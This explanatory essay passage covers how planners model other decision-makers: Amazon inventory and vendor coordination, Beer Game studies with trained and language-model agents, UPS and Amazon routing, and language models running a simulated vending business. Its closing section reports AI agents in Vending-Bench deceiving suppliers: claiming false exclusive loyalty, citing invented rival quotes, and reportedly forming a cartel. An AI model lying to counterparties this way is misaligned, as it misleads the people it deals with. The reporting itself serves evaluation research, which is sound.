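In more recent Amazon research, *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) apply the same approach to perishable goods, returns and choosing between two sources of supply. They again treat demand, cost and price as exogenous, meaning independent of the retailer's orders, so that they can evaluate any policy on historical data.

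In principle, this framework can also represent suppliers who react. Wan and colleagues prove that any decision problem with finitely many states, actions and rewards can be rewritten as an exogenous one. For a supplier, this means separating chance events, such as a machine breaking down, from the supplier's responses, such as how it divides its remaining stock among customers. The responses become part of the known rule, so somebody has to know them before replay can work.

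*How mechanism design theory helps optimize Amazon-vendor collaboration* (2026) describes Flo Pro, a newer Amazon system that deals with information delivery records don't contain. Normally, Amazon decides how many units it wants at each warehouse, and the supplier decides how much of the order to fill. Amazon doesn't know that the supplier could reach a different warehouse much more cheaply, and the supplier doesn't want to reveal its costs.

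In Flo Pro, a coordinating program proposes a delivery plan and a set of prices. Amazon's software and the supplier's software each return the plan that is best for their own company at those prices, and the coordinator adjusts its proposal until the plans agree. The supplier then pays Amazon whatever the agreed plan costs Amazon compared with its own first choice. Suppose sending a shipment to another warehouse saves the supplier 800 and costs Amazon 300. The supplier pays Amazon 300 and keeps 500. If the change saved the supplier only 200, the original plan would stand, because the saving would be less than Amazon's cost.

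The payment depends on Amazon's cost, not on the savings the supplier reports, so the supplier can't lower its payment by lying about them. A false report could only lead to a plan that suits the supplier less. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) sets out the theory. According to Amazon's article, neither side gains by misreporting its costs. This is more plausible for the supplier than for Amazon, which receives the payment and might collect more by overstating its own cost.

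Flo Pro's designers reasoned about what suppliers want, since their method assumes that each side pursues its own interest, but Amazon's software doesn't have to. It receives the supplier's replies to a series of proposals, never the supplier's costs, and the supplier's own software represents the supplier's goals. Amazon tried the system for nine weeks with one large manufacturer and says that it saved money, but gives no figure. Amazon also doesn't specify what should happen when the supplier runs short and can't deliver the agreed amount, a problem that the learned model of arrivals addresses.

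For ordinary weekly orders, modelling suppliers more accurately probably increased reward by roughly 3 per cent. Amazon added a statistical relationship between orders and deliveries, which did not represent any supplier's beliefs or goals.

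## The Beer Game: supply chains where other people also decide

Amazon's models assume that a supplier's available stock doesn't depend on what Amazon orders. In many supply chains, though, each company's orders affect how the others order and ship, so a planner that joins the chain changes the behaviour it is trying to predict. Researchers have long studied this situation with a classroom exercise called the Beer Game, and they have now replaced some or all of the players with trained networks and language models.

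### How the game works

Four players run a supply chain for beer: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week the retailer receives customers' orders, ships what it can and orders more from the wholesaler. The wholesaler orders from the distributor in the same way, and the distributor orders from the factory, which decides how much to brew. In a typical version, an order takes two weeks to reach the next player and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive. A player who can't fill an order owes the missing units as a backlog. Each unit in stock might cost 0.50 a week and each unit of backlog 1.00, and the team tries to keep its total cost low.

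The players may not talk to each other. Only the retailer sees what customers order. The other players see only their own stock, deliveries and incoming orders. In the classic version, customers order four units a week for four weeks and eight a week after that.

This small change usually causes large swings. The retailer runs short and orders extra, the wholesaler mistakes the larger order for a trend and orders even more, and the factory brews far more beer than customers will buy. This is the *bullwhip effect*, in which orders vary more than demand, and the variation grows with each stage further from the customer. If *q*ₖ is the weekly order placed by stage *k*, the effect is present when Var(*q*ₖ)/Var(*q*ₖ₋₁) is greater than 1.

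In 1989 John Sterman of MIT published an analysis of games played by real teams. The teams' costs averaged about ten times what he calculated they would have been if every player had followed the best version of a simple ordering rule. He found that players largely neglected the beer they had ordered but not yet received.

Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, adapt Sterman's description of human ordering into a formula:

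order = order just received + 0.5 × (target stock − stock) + 0.2 × (target on order − amount on order),

with any negative result replaced by zero. Suppose a player wants 4 units in stock and 16 on order. The player has a backlog of 4, which counts as a stock of −4, and 24 units on order, so the 8 missing units are already on their way. If customers have just ordered 4, a player who gave both gaps a weight of 0.5 would order 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. The human-like formula gives 4 + 4 − 1.6 = 6.4. A player who repeats this for several weeks will have a full warehouse when the deliveries arrive.

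The mistake concerns the player's own orders, so correcting it takes careful bookkeeping and no insight into the other players.

### Inflated orders and the Lucas critique

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang showed in 1997 that the bullwhip effect can occur even when companies are perfectly rational. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes the three identified, including how companies infer demand from orders, ordering in batches, price changes and rationing.

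Rationing matters most here because it gives buyers a reason to react to the supplier's policy. Suppose a supplier has 100 units and two buyers who each need 80, and it divides the stock in proportion to their orders. If both order 80, each gets 50. If buyer A orders 160 and buyer B orders 80, A gets 100 × 160/240 = 67 units and B gets 33. To receive all 80 units, A must order four times as much as B, or 320. But B can reason the same way and order four times 320, or 1,280. If inflated orders cost nothing, the buyers have no reason to stop. If both order the same inflated amount, each gets 50 units, just as they would have by ordering 80.

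Suppose a supplier has had plenty of stock for years. Buyers ordered what they needed, so the supplier's AI planner learned from thousands of accurate records that an order equals a need. Then a shortage begins, and the supplier announces that it will divide stock in proportion to orders. Buyers inflate their orders to get a larger share, and the planner, which predicted orders for 160 units, receives orders for 1,600. If it still treats orders as needs, it may recommend building a factory to meet demand that doesn't exist.

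The economist Robert Lucas made the general point about government policy in 1976. Economists had been predicting the effects of new policies from estimates of how households and companies behaved under past ones. Lucas objected that people's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships on which the prediction rests. More data from the old policy doesn't help, because the old relationship was accurate under that policy.

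As with the standing orders in the earlier example, a response function is enough if the supplier has rationed this way many times. Otherwise the planner needs at least a basic intentional model, in which each buyer wants 80 units and knows how the supplier will divide the stock.

### A trained network with human-like partners

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues tested how well a trained agent plays when its partners order badly. Their agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the eventual cost of each possible order and chooses the cheapest. Its inputs are its own stock, backlog, deliveries and orders for the last five or ten weeks. It has no information about its partners' stock or costs, and treats the partners as part of its environment. They trained it on up to 60,000 simulated games.

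After each training game, the researchers adjusted the agent's score to reflect the whole team's cost. They did this because in some versions only the retailer pays for shortages, so a distributor could minimize its own costs by never ordering anything.

They compared the network with a *base-stock* rule, which orders enough each week to bring stock plus incoming orders, minus backlog, up to a fixed level. In the simplest version of the game, this rule is optimal if everyone follows it. When its three partners followed the rule, the network's costs were on average 2.3 per cent higher than the rule's.

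The results changed when the three partners used the human-like formula. A team of four human-like players had an average cost of 45.1. Replacing one of them gave these team costs:

| Role replaced | Base-stock rule | Trained network | Saving from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 36.5 | 35.1 | 4% |
| Wholesaler | 33.3 | 25.7 | 23% |
| Distributor | 33.0 | 18.3 | 45% |
| Factory | 31.5 | 6.6 | 79% |

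In three harder versions with larger orders, the network's costs were 24, 21 and 60 per cent lower than the rule's on average when the partners were human-like.

Two things inflate the large apparent loss from planning as if partners were rational. First, the fixed levels in the base-stock rule were the right ones for rational partners, and nobody searched for better ones to use with human-like partners. Different levels might have recovered much of the loss, as a different constant did for the buyer in the earlier invented example who assumed that the supplier always delivers half. Second, the trained factory learned to exploit the fact that shortages cost nothing except at the retailer, which is knowledge of the game's costs rather than of how people order.

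The researchers trained a separate network for each kind of partner, so the study doesn't measure how well a network works with partners unlike those it trained with. The base-stock rule gives some indication, since it was designed for one kind of partner and did badly with another. The researchers also took networks trained with rational partners and trained them further with human-like ones, while changing the costs and customer demand. The retrained networks beat the base-stock rule by 38 per cent. Retraining took about 4 per cent of the original computing time, largely because it didn't require another search for good training settings.

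Retraining is easy when a computer can simulate thousands of games with the new partner, but a company that orders weekly from a real supplier gets only 52 observations a year. The company could instead train its planner with many simulated partners, each using a formula fitted to a different real team, so that the planner learns to tell from recent orders which kind of partner it has.

Real partners may also change the formula they use to place orders. The simulated partners always react to shortages in the same way, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2. People could notice that the factory now leaves them short on purpose and start to exaggerate their orders, so the trained factory's saving of 79 per cent could be much smaller with them.

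### Language models in all four roles

Long and colleagues replaced all four players with language-model agents. They ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same demand and instructions every time. They then compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Earlier studies found that students and experienced managers get similar results in this game.

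Older models such as GPT-4o mini incurred about twice the costs of the student teams. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 per cent lower than the students' without any special preparation, and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, were 77 per cent lower. These two percentages are approximate because the published averages imply a student cost of about 5,900 for the first and 6,900 for the second. The best combination of model, shared data and spending limits reduced costs by up to 80 per cent compared with the students.

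The agents were much less impressive from one run to the next:

| Team of four agents | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after shared training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

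GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than the average student team's. Differences between runs also grew over the weeks and from the retailer to the factory, even when customers ordered four units every week. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip". A partner in such a chain would have trouble predicting an agent's orders from its past ones, because the same agent in the same position may order a different amount next time.

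The researchers had Qwen-3 4B answer 10 or 100 times for each order and used the most common answer, but the variation remained. Voting should have reduced it if the only cause were randomness in the models' answers. They attribute the variation to poor ordering habits, including overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer already on the way.

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the same neglect of orders on the way in models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. They ran 32 games of 20 weeks for each arrangement of agents, with customer demand drawn at random from 0 to 8. Every arrangement produced both this neglect and a bullwhip effect. A simple formula that tracks recent demand and subtracts incoming deliveries showed neither problem to a statistically significant degree, though the researchers don't report its cost.

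Jiang and colleagues also found that giving one of the three upstream roles to a stronger reasoning model, while leaving the others unchanged, lowered that player's own costs but raised the team's total. They describe this as self-interested behaviour, but they had given each agent the goal of reducing its own costs, so the result is weak evidence of what the models would do if given the team's goal.

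### Shared information and further training

Long and colleagues had a central program tell every agent the current week's customer demand, so the factory no longer had to infer from the distributor's orders whether customers were buying more beer. Costs fell by 38 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 25 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 7 per cent for Qwen-3 4B.

Giving GPT-4o mini a five-week demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied reduced its costs by 69 per cent, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra data than with the current demand figure alone. Sharing stock levels or the amount on order helped little and often strengthened the bullwhip effect.

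Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that sharing stock and backlog levels cut total costs by 9 to 27 per cent for every team whose agents all used the same model. The difference may come from their instructions. Agents with shared data were also told to use it to make "globally optimal decisions", while the others were told to rely on local information. The experiment therefore changed the agents' goal as well as their data. Testing a third group with the shared data but not the new goal would show which change mattered.

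Further training had a larger effect. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play groups of simulated games, then trained it to favour decisions that led to lower costs than others in the same group. One model played all four roles, but each copy saw only its own position during play. Average cost fell by 40 per cent, from 1,585 to 952, on a demand pattern not used in training.

Training a separate model for each role on that role's own costs did worse than no training. The researchers conclude that training needs cost information from the whole chain, but the most successful version of the shared training also scored each decision by that player's own later costs. The benefit seems to have come from having one model learn from all four roles. If the separate models trained at the same time, each was also learning to deal with partners whose behaviour kept changing, which is a small-scale version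 of Lucas's problem.

Shared training has a weakness too, because the model practised only with copies of itself. Long and colleagues don't report how it plays with people or with another company's model, although most real supply chains would include both.

The spending limit was a much simpler improvement. It capped each agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand and reduced Qwen-3 4B's costs by 22 per cent. This fixed constraint on the planner prevents panic buying without modelling any partner, but somebody has to know roughly what total demand will be in order to set it. According to the paper, a loose limit gives little protection and a tight one stops an agent from responding to a real increase in demand.

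### Whether good play needed a model of the partners

Jiang and colleagues write that a player in this game must become a "mind-reader" who works out the intentions and fears behind each order. Their experiments don't test this claim. They compared stronger and weaker models, with and without shared stock levels, and acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover whether an agent can detect and adapt to a partner's limited rationality.

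Agents improved most when they knew customer demand, had a spending limit or had practised the game, all of which demand less than modelling the other players. With human-like partners, the deep Q-network needed at most a response function, and it may have learned only an ordering habit that suits such partners. These partners were a formula with a few fixed numbers, so a richer model could not have helped, and a model of intentions could show an advantage only with partners who have them.

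The Beer Game is also an easy case for simple models. Every supplier has one customer, so players don't compete for scarce stock or gain by inflating their orders. The players share a goal, and the rules never change. A harder version would have two retailers, played by people, buying from one wholesaler. Halfway through, the wholesaler would switch from filling orders in turn to dividing its stock in proportion to the size of each order. One agent would receive only shared sales data, another would also have a formula fitted to the retailers' earlier orders, and a third would be asked to predict orders from what each retailer wants and knows. If Lucas's critique matters in practice, the agent with the fitted formula should do worst just after the switch and recover as new data arrive.

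A planner might also ask a person who knows the partners. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) let agents consult a user during 240 games and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged this. An agent's independence was only weakly related to its costs, which tended to be lower for more independent distributors and higher for more independent retailers. But the "user" was a program that approved every request, so the agents couldn't learn anything by asking. Deliveries also took at least four weeks in a ten-week game, so many orders were placed too late to arrive before the game ended.

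### Using contracts to make partners predictable

A defender of simple models can reply that companies don't have to predict a partner's reactions if they can remove the reason for them. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang suggested that in a shortage, suppliers should divide stock according to past sales instead of current orders. If the two buyers each sold 80 units last month, each gets 50 no matter how much it orders. Neither gains by ordering 320, so buyers go back to ordering what they need, and the supplier's old rule works again.

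Sharing data has a similar effect. A factory that can see the retailer's till receipts doesn't need to guess why the distributor ordered more. This works best with data that a partner can't easily distort. A buyer who inflates orders could inflate a forecast too, but would find it harder to fake sales.

These arrangements simplify the weekly planner's job, but their designer has to consider how people will respond. Under the past-sales rule, a buyer that expects a shortage could cut prices beforehand to raise its recorded sales. If it sells 120 units while the other buyer sells 80, its share rises from 50 to 60.

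A ban on cancelling orders raises the same difficulty. Suppose the buyers pay 2 per unit, resell at 10 and can't return what they don't sell. If buyer B orders 80 and the shortage continues, buyer A gets 30 more units by ordering 320 instead of 80, which adds 240 to its profit. If supply recovers before delivery, all 320 units arrive and A loses 480 on the 240 units it doesn't need. Ordering 320 is worse than ordering 80 only if the chance of recovery is above one in three, and a smaller exaggeration may be profitable even then. The supplier can't tell whether the ban will work without estimating what the buyers earn and what they expect.

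Once a good contract is in place, a planner can enter the supplier as a fixed constraint, such as 50 units a month. This works only while the supplier prefers to honour the contract. If the contract sets a penalty of 3 for each missing unit, and another customer offers 5 more per unit during a shortage, the supplier gains 2 on every unit it diverts. The buyer could not see this risk in its delivery records if no past shortage had been severe enough to prompt such an offer.

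## Delivery routing and what drivers know

Routing software usually proposes the order of a driver's delivery stops, and the driver can change it. The software solves a version of the *travelling salesman problem*, which is to find the quickest route that visits every stop once.

The quickest route on a map can be a poor one in practice. When Amazon announced a routing contest in 2021, it said that drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together (quoted in Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021, *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*). Drivers may also avoid streets near schools in the morning and visit offices when someone is likely to be in (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025, *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*). Those who make similar rounds every day spend less time looking for doors and packages.

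A planner could store most of these facts as numbers. If two shops are one minute apart on the map but the driver needs five more minutes to park, someone can change the travel time to six minutes. The difficulty is that the planner's data doesn't include what the driver knows about parking.

### UPS's ORION system

Since the 1970s, UPS, the American parcel company, has given its drivers a "base route", an order of streets that engineers set for each area and kept for two years or more. Drivers roughly followed it and used their own judgement to adjust for the day's packages. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company developed software called ORION to make those adjustments instead.

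The first version looked for the cheapest route that met all the delivery deadlines. A team followed its routes by car for several months and concluded that drivers couldn't use them. The routes had no consistent pattern from day to day and didn't account for how workers had loaded the van, so drivers needed longer to find each package. Some businesses would have received their deliveries near the end of the day, when the driver was due to collect parcels from them. The maps also put some customers in the wrong place. UPS halted the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or shut the project down.

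UPS had been delivering packages for about a century but had few written rules for what made a route good. The team spent months building routes by hand and arguing about them, and eventually decided to put the base route back into the calculation. From past deliveries, they worked out where each customer would fall if a driver followed the base route strictly. A customer might be third on a quiet day and tenth on a busy one. ORION then adds a penalty for leaving that range, so that roughly

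cost of a route = travel + waiting + penalties for lateness + Σ *b*ᵢ × (places by which customer *i* falls outside the usual range),

where *b*ᵢ is the penalty per place. If the range is third to tenth and the penalty is 2, making this customer the fourteenth stop adds 8 to the cost. ORION will do it only if it saves more than 8 elsewhere. Planners can change the ranges, for example to follow the base route closely at Christmas, when the vans are full. ORION also adds penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets.

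These penalties are a softer form of fixed constraint. They represent the driver's habits but not the reasons for them, and UPS had taught its drivers many of those habits. It's hard to say how much the penalties improved the routes, because the team corrected the maps at the same time.

Getting people to use ORION took a separate effort. The team built a computer game in which managers competed against each other and the software to find the best route. They also took executives out in vans to follow optimised routes. During one ride, the vice president of industrial engineering asked whether UPS had been rewarding drivers for doing the wrong thing. Every driver had to take two simulated rides before UPS required them to follow the new routes. At the time of the paper, 700 people were working full time on introducing ORION, and each route took an average of six days of training and data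 correction. These staff, rather than ORION, had to understand what would persuade a driver or a manager.

Holland and colleagues report that ORION cost $295 million to develop and introduce and had saved $320 million by December 2015. They expected it to save $300 million to $400 million and 100 million miles of driving a year once all 55,000 American drivers were using it. The mileage reduction is about seven miles per driver per working day. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* reports that one mile per driver per day is worth $50 million, so seven miles would be worth about $350 million. All these figures come from UPS, although a finance unit with no stake in the project checked the savings.

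The savings show that ORION adjusts the base route better than drivers do on average. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers do better than ORION, partly because its data have shortcomings, and that a small percentage of drivers and managers still dislike it.

UPS has since added more of what drivers know to its data. Satellite positioning devices record where drivers park and hand over packages, and the company uses these records to correct its maps. AJOT's *UPS deploys purpose built navigation for UPS service personnel* describes a later tool that directs drivers to loading docks and other preferred delivery points. UPS also announced a version of ORION that recalculates routes during the day as traffic and orders change. Finding the right loading dock for the 100-kilogram batch might once have required a driver who had been there before, but after one recorded visit the dock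 can be marked on the map.

### The Amazon routing challenge

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a contest to try to learn drivers' knowledge from their past routes. The 2,285 participants received 6,112 routes from 17 American depots, with an average of 148 stops per route. The data for each route included the estimated travel time between every pair of stops, package sizes, some delivery deadlines and the order in which the driver visited the stops. Amazon graded 2,718 of the routes as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low, but did not disclose its reasons.

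Entrants had to predict the drivers' sequences on 3,072 hidden routes. The score was the product of two measures of how much the predicted sequence differed from the actual one. The first measure used only the order of the stops, and the second also used the travel times between them. A perfect match scored 0.

Cook and colleagues first calculated the quickest possible routes for 1,107 high-quality examples. These took an average of 181 minutes of driving, while the drivers' own routes took 204 minutes, or 12.9 per cent longer. The researchers then looked for patterns that could explain the difference.

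Amazon labels each stop with a zone such as A-2.1D, and the most obvious pattern was that drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next. They also tended to visit the zones in a snaking order. One driver went through A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then came back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C. Cook and colleagues turned these patterns into rules. They also matched each new route to the past route from the same depot that shared the most zones with it, giving more weight to high-quality routes, and copied parts of the past route's zone order.

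They gave the rules to a classical optimiser. It starts with a random route, removes three or four links and reconnects the pieces in a different order. It keeps the change if the route becomes quicker without breaking the rules more than before. It does this many times from several starting points, then chooses the route with the lowest value of

1,500 × penalty for broken rules + travel time in seconds.

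Even a minor broken rule has a penalty of 1, so it counts as much as 25 minutes of driving. The following scores are for the 1,107 examples, using an improved version of the winning program:

| What determined the route | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Quickest route | 0.070 |
| Quickest route that finishes each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| The same, with zone order from a similar past route | 0.033 |
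| The same, with patterns in the zone labels | 0.020 |
| Quickest route that follows the driver's actual zone order | 0.005 |

The rules removed about 70 per cent of the score difference between the quickest routes and the drivers' routes. In the contest, the entry scored 0.0248 and won the $100,000 first prize, ahead of entries that scored 0.0353 and 0.0391. The contest allowed 12 hours for learning from the past routes, enough to train a large neural network, but the winners' program took only 109 seconds.

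Other researchers have since used the same data. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) also extracted readable rules from the routes, and it predicted the routes better than models that learned only travel costs. *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023) describes a neural network that raised the average accuracy of predicting the first four stops from about 23 to 31 per cent. Predicting the exact next stop is evidently much harder than predicting the general shape of a route.

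### What the contest rewarded

The contest is good evidence that a few constraints inferred from behaviour can reproduce much of what drivers do. It is weaker evidence about what drivers know, because they were adjusting routes proposed by Amazon's software. Amazon didn't release the proposed routes, and Cook and colleagues say it is difficult to assess how far their rules recover drivers' behaviour rather than Amazon's planning process.

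The last row of the table suggests that much of it may be the planning process. Once the optimiser had the right zone order, its remaining error was only 0.005, although it had no information about parking or difficult roads within a zone. Cook and colleagues think the large-scale patterns are probably due to Amazon's algorithms and the small adjustments to drivers. If so, the contest mostly rewarded entrants for predicting the software's output, and drivers' knowledge of individual streets hardly affected the score. The data also contained few repeated visits to the same street, so the researchers couldn't learn many street-level rules.

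The contest also rewarded resemblance to past routes, regardless of how good those routes were. Drivers missed 647 delivery deadlines on the 1,107 routes. When Cook and colleagues added the deadlines to their best set of rules, the score got worse, from about 0.020 to 0.021. An entrant who tried harder to deliver on time could lose to one who matched the drivers' late deliveries. Chemistry models trained on published reactions have the same weakness, since they can match chemists' habits without finding conditions that work better.

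A better contest would have sent drivers out with the entrants' routes and measured shift length, failed deliveries and accidents. The 23 minutes of extra driving might be wasted or might save half an hour of parking and searching for packages. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) treats cost and drivers' preferences as separate objectives, which at least lets a company see how much more a familiar route would cost.

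### How often drivers depart from the plan

Drivers often change the planned order of their stops. In a 2018 project at MIT, Li and Phillips studied 55,525 delivery routes of a large soft-drink company. Drivers changed the order on 75 per cent of the routes (80 per cent in the United States and 46 per cent in Mexico). The altered routes were 2.6 per cent longer than planned overall and 12.1 per cent longer in Mexico, measured in straight lines between stops.

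Li and Phillips conclude that drivers' departures from their planned routes added no economic value, but their evidence supports only the claim that the departures didn't shorten the distance. A driver who goes further to avoid a traffic jam, or to reach a shop before it closes, looks inefficient on this measure even if the whole shift takes less time.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul measured time instead. They studied 54,390 routes from the Chinese delivery company Cainiao in Shanghai and calculated the fastest order for each. Couriers chose the next stop on the fastest route 47 per cent of the time. They did so 65 per cent of the time with two packages left and less than 30 per cent of the time with 14 or more. The median route's predicted time was 54 per cent longer than that of the calculated route, and only about 6 per cent of routes were as fast as the calculated one or faster.

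Couriers seemed to favour stops that were physically close, even when going further first would have saved time later. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also found that couriers who chose slower sequences didn't beat their predicted times, as they might have if they had been avoiding traffic. ORION, by contrast, sometimes skips nearby stops. Transport Topics describes it sending a driver straight past several houses because coming back later was cheaper.

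The 54 per cent figure probably overestimates the harm. The researchers didn't know what directions the couriers had received, so they measured departures from a calculated ideal rather than from a plan. They also used predicted travel times. An optimiser that chooses the lowest of many uncertain estimates tends to choose ones that are too low, so the "fastest" routes would probably take longer than predicted. The study is also not a good test of experience, because it counts couriers as experienced after only 11 days of work. The median excess was almost the same for both groups, at 54 and 55 per cent.

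Past routes include both helpful and harmful changes to the planned route, and usually nobody recorded why drivers made them. A company could tell the helpful changes from the harmful ones by asking drivers to follow the plan exactly on randomly chosen days and letting them change it on others. If drivers also recorded their reasons, planners could add the useful ones to the map.

### Predicting whether a driver will follow the plan

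A route that a driver will ignore may save less time than a slower one that the driver will follow. In an invented example, the quickest plan saves 20 minutes a shift and a more familiar plan saves 12, but abandoning either one wastes 10. The driver would follow the quickest plan 30 per cent of the time and the familiar one 90 per cent of the time. On average, the quickest plan then loses 1 minute (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) and the familiar one saves 9.8 (0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 10). A planner that assumes the driver always follows the plan would choose the quickest one, and so do almost 11 minutes a shift worse than a planner that accounts for the driver's behaviour.

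A fixed rule in favour of familiar routes, like ORION's, would solve the problem for this driver, but it would waste 8 minutes with a new driver who follows whatever route is on the screen. So predicting whether each driver will follow a suggested route could be worthwhile if drivers differ enough.

Some recent systems predict parts of this behaviour. *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning* (2025) tested three kinds of neural network on more than 20,000 past routes and reports accuracy 19 per cent better than earlier methods. Konovalenko and Iversen's *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (2024) contains planned and actual sequences with a code for each driver, so researchers can test whether knowing the driver improves such predictions.

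*ORBITER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts which order a courier will collect next. It combines trained predictors with a language model that examines cases where the predictors disagree. In four Chinese cities, it was right 51.5 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 28 per cent for always guessing the nearest order. Removing the trained predictors reduced its accuracy by 38 per cent, but replacing the language model's reasoning with a weighted vote reduced it by only 6 per cent. For this task, records of couriers' choices contributed much more to accuracy than the language model's general knowledge of people. The system does not predict whether couriers would obey an instruction.

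Research on driver compliance mostly concerns ordinary traffic. Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, estimate each driver's probability of accepting a recommended route and choose recommendations accordingly. Their predictions were about 86 per cent accurate, but the drivers were simulated. *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (2025) uses tolls to make drivers more likely to comply.

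Compliance can also depend on the quality of earlier advice. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an evacuation in which travellers become less willing to follow directions after a slow detour. The planner learns a single response function for all travellers as it goes, but it learns nothing about compliance when it recommends the road they would have taken anyway. It performed better than planners that considered only the current period, even when those planners were given the true response function from the start.

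No delivery company appears to have published a trial of routes planned around each driver's predicted compliance. These systems use response functions at most, and none needs to represent what a driver believes.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest influencing couriers more directly by showing them only two or three good choices for the next stop. Couriers would still feel some control, so they might be less likely to reject the software's advice. Nobody has tested this yet. It could prevent some bad choices, but a courier who knows that a customer left off the list is about to leave home could no longer correct the plan.

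## Language models running shops

A language model that runs a shop can write to people. It can ask a supplier for a discount, interview a job applicant or answer a customer who wants a refund, so it can change what people believe as well as respond to what they do. An ordering system only chooses order quantities, a routing program only chooses a sequence of stops, and the language models in the Beer Game only placed orders. If modelling other people's beliefs and wishes is useful in ordinary business, the effects should be easiest to see in a shop.

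### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests language models on a simulated business in *Vending-Bench 2*. The model starts with $500 and one vending machine, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, emails them, places orders, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end, usually averaged over five or six runs.

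Some suppliers are honest but still try to get as much as they can from a buyer. Others quote unreasonable prices or agree to one deal and then substitute a worse one. Deliveries can arrive late, a reliable supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time.

An agent running a shop needs to model customers and suppliers differently. Simulated sales depend on factors such as the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price, so to set prices the agent needs only a function that predicts sales from these factors. Suppliers read and answer its emails, so its wording can affect what it pays.

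An earlier version of the test mostly exposed poor bookkeeping. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that every model had runs that went wrong because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" loop of irrelevant messages. These failures didn't coincide with the model's context window (the text it can consider at once) filling up, which Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, took as evidence that memory limits weren't the cause. The second version gave models better tools for notes and reminders and added the difficult suppliers, so it tests record-keeping less and dealing with people more.

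### Predicting, persuading and deceiving

An agent can use what it knows about a supplier in three ways. Suppose it offers a price *p* and sends a message *m*.

- To *predict* the supplier is to estimate P(accept | *p*, *m*), the chance that the supplier will accept, or the chance that the goods will arrive after payment.
- To *persuade* the supplier is to choose a truthful message that raises the chance of acceptance, such as a promise of regular orders that the agent intends to keep.
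- To *deceive* the supplier is to choose a message that the agent has reason to think is false, in order to raise that chance.

An agent can predict how suppliers will behave without persuading or deceiving them. It might ask ten wholesalers for a quote, buy from the cheapest and drop any that fail to deliver. Persuasion and deception both require some prediction of how the supplier will react, but the prediction can be crude. "Your competitor is cheaper" is a stock phrase in bargaining, and a language model may have learned from its training text that it often works. The model could rely on that pattern without representing what this particular supplier believes.

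It is hard to decide which false statements are deceptive, because models often misremember prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule excludes honest mistakes, but it may also miss lies told after the true figure has left the context window.

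### From too much trust to invented quotes

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did badly because it was poor at predicting how suppliers would behave. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs' explanation that the model had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers." It once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to be out of business. It also paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro relied on honest suppliers and finished with just under $5,500. Finding an honest supplier requires predicting how suppliers will behave, but it doesn't require changing anyone's mind.

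In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average to about $8,000, partly by lying. According to Claude World, it told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. The supplier cut its price by 40 per cent, but Opus 4.6 had also bought from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier. It also cited rival quotes of 50 to 80 cents for chips, though no such quotes appeared in the simulation. Its successor, Opus 4.7, also invented quotes and averaged about $10,900.

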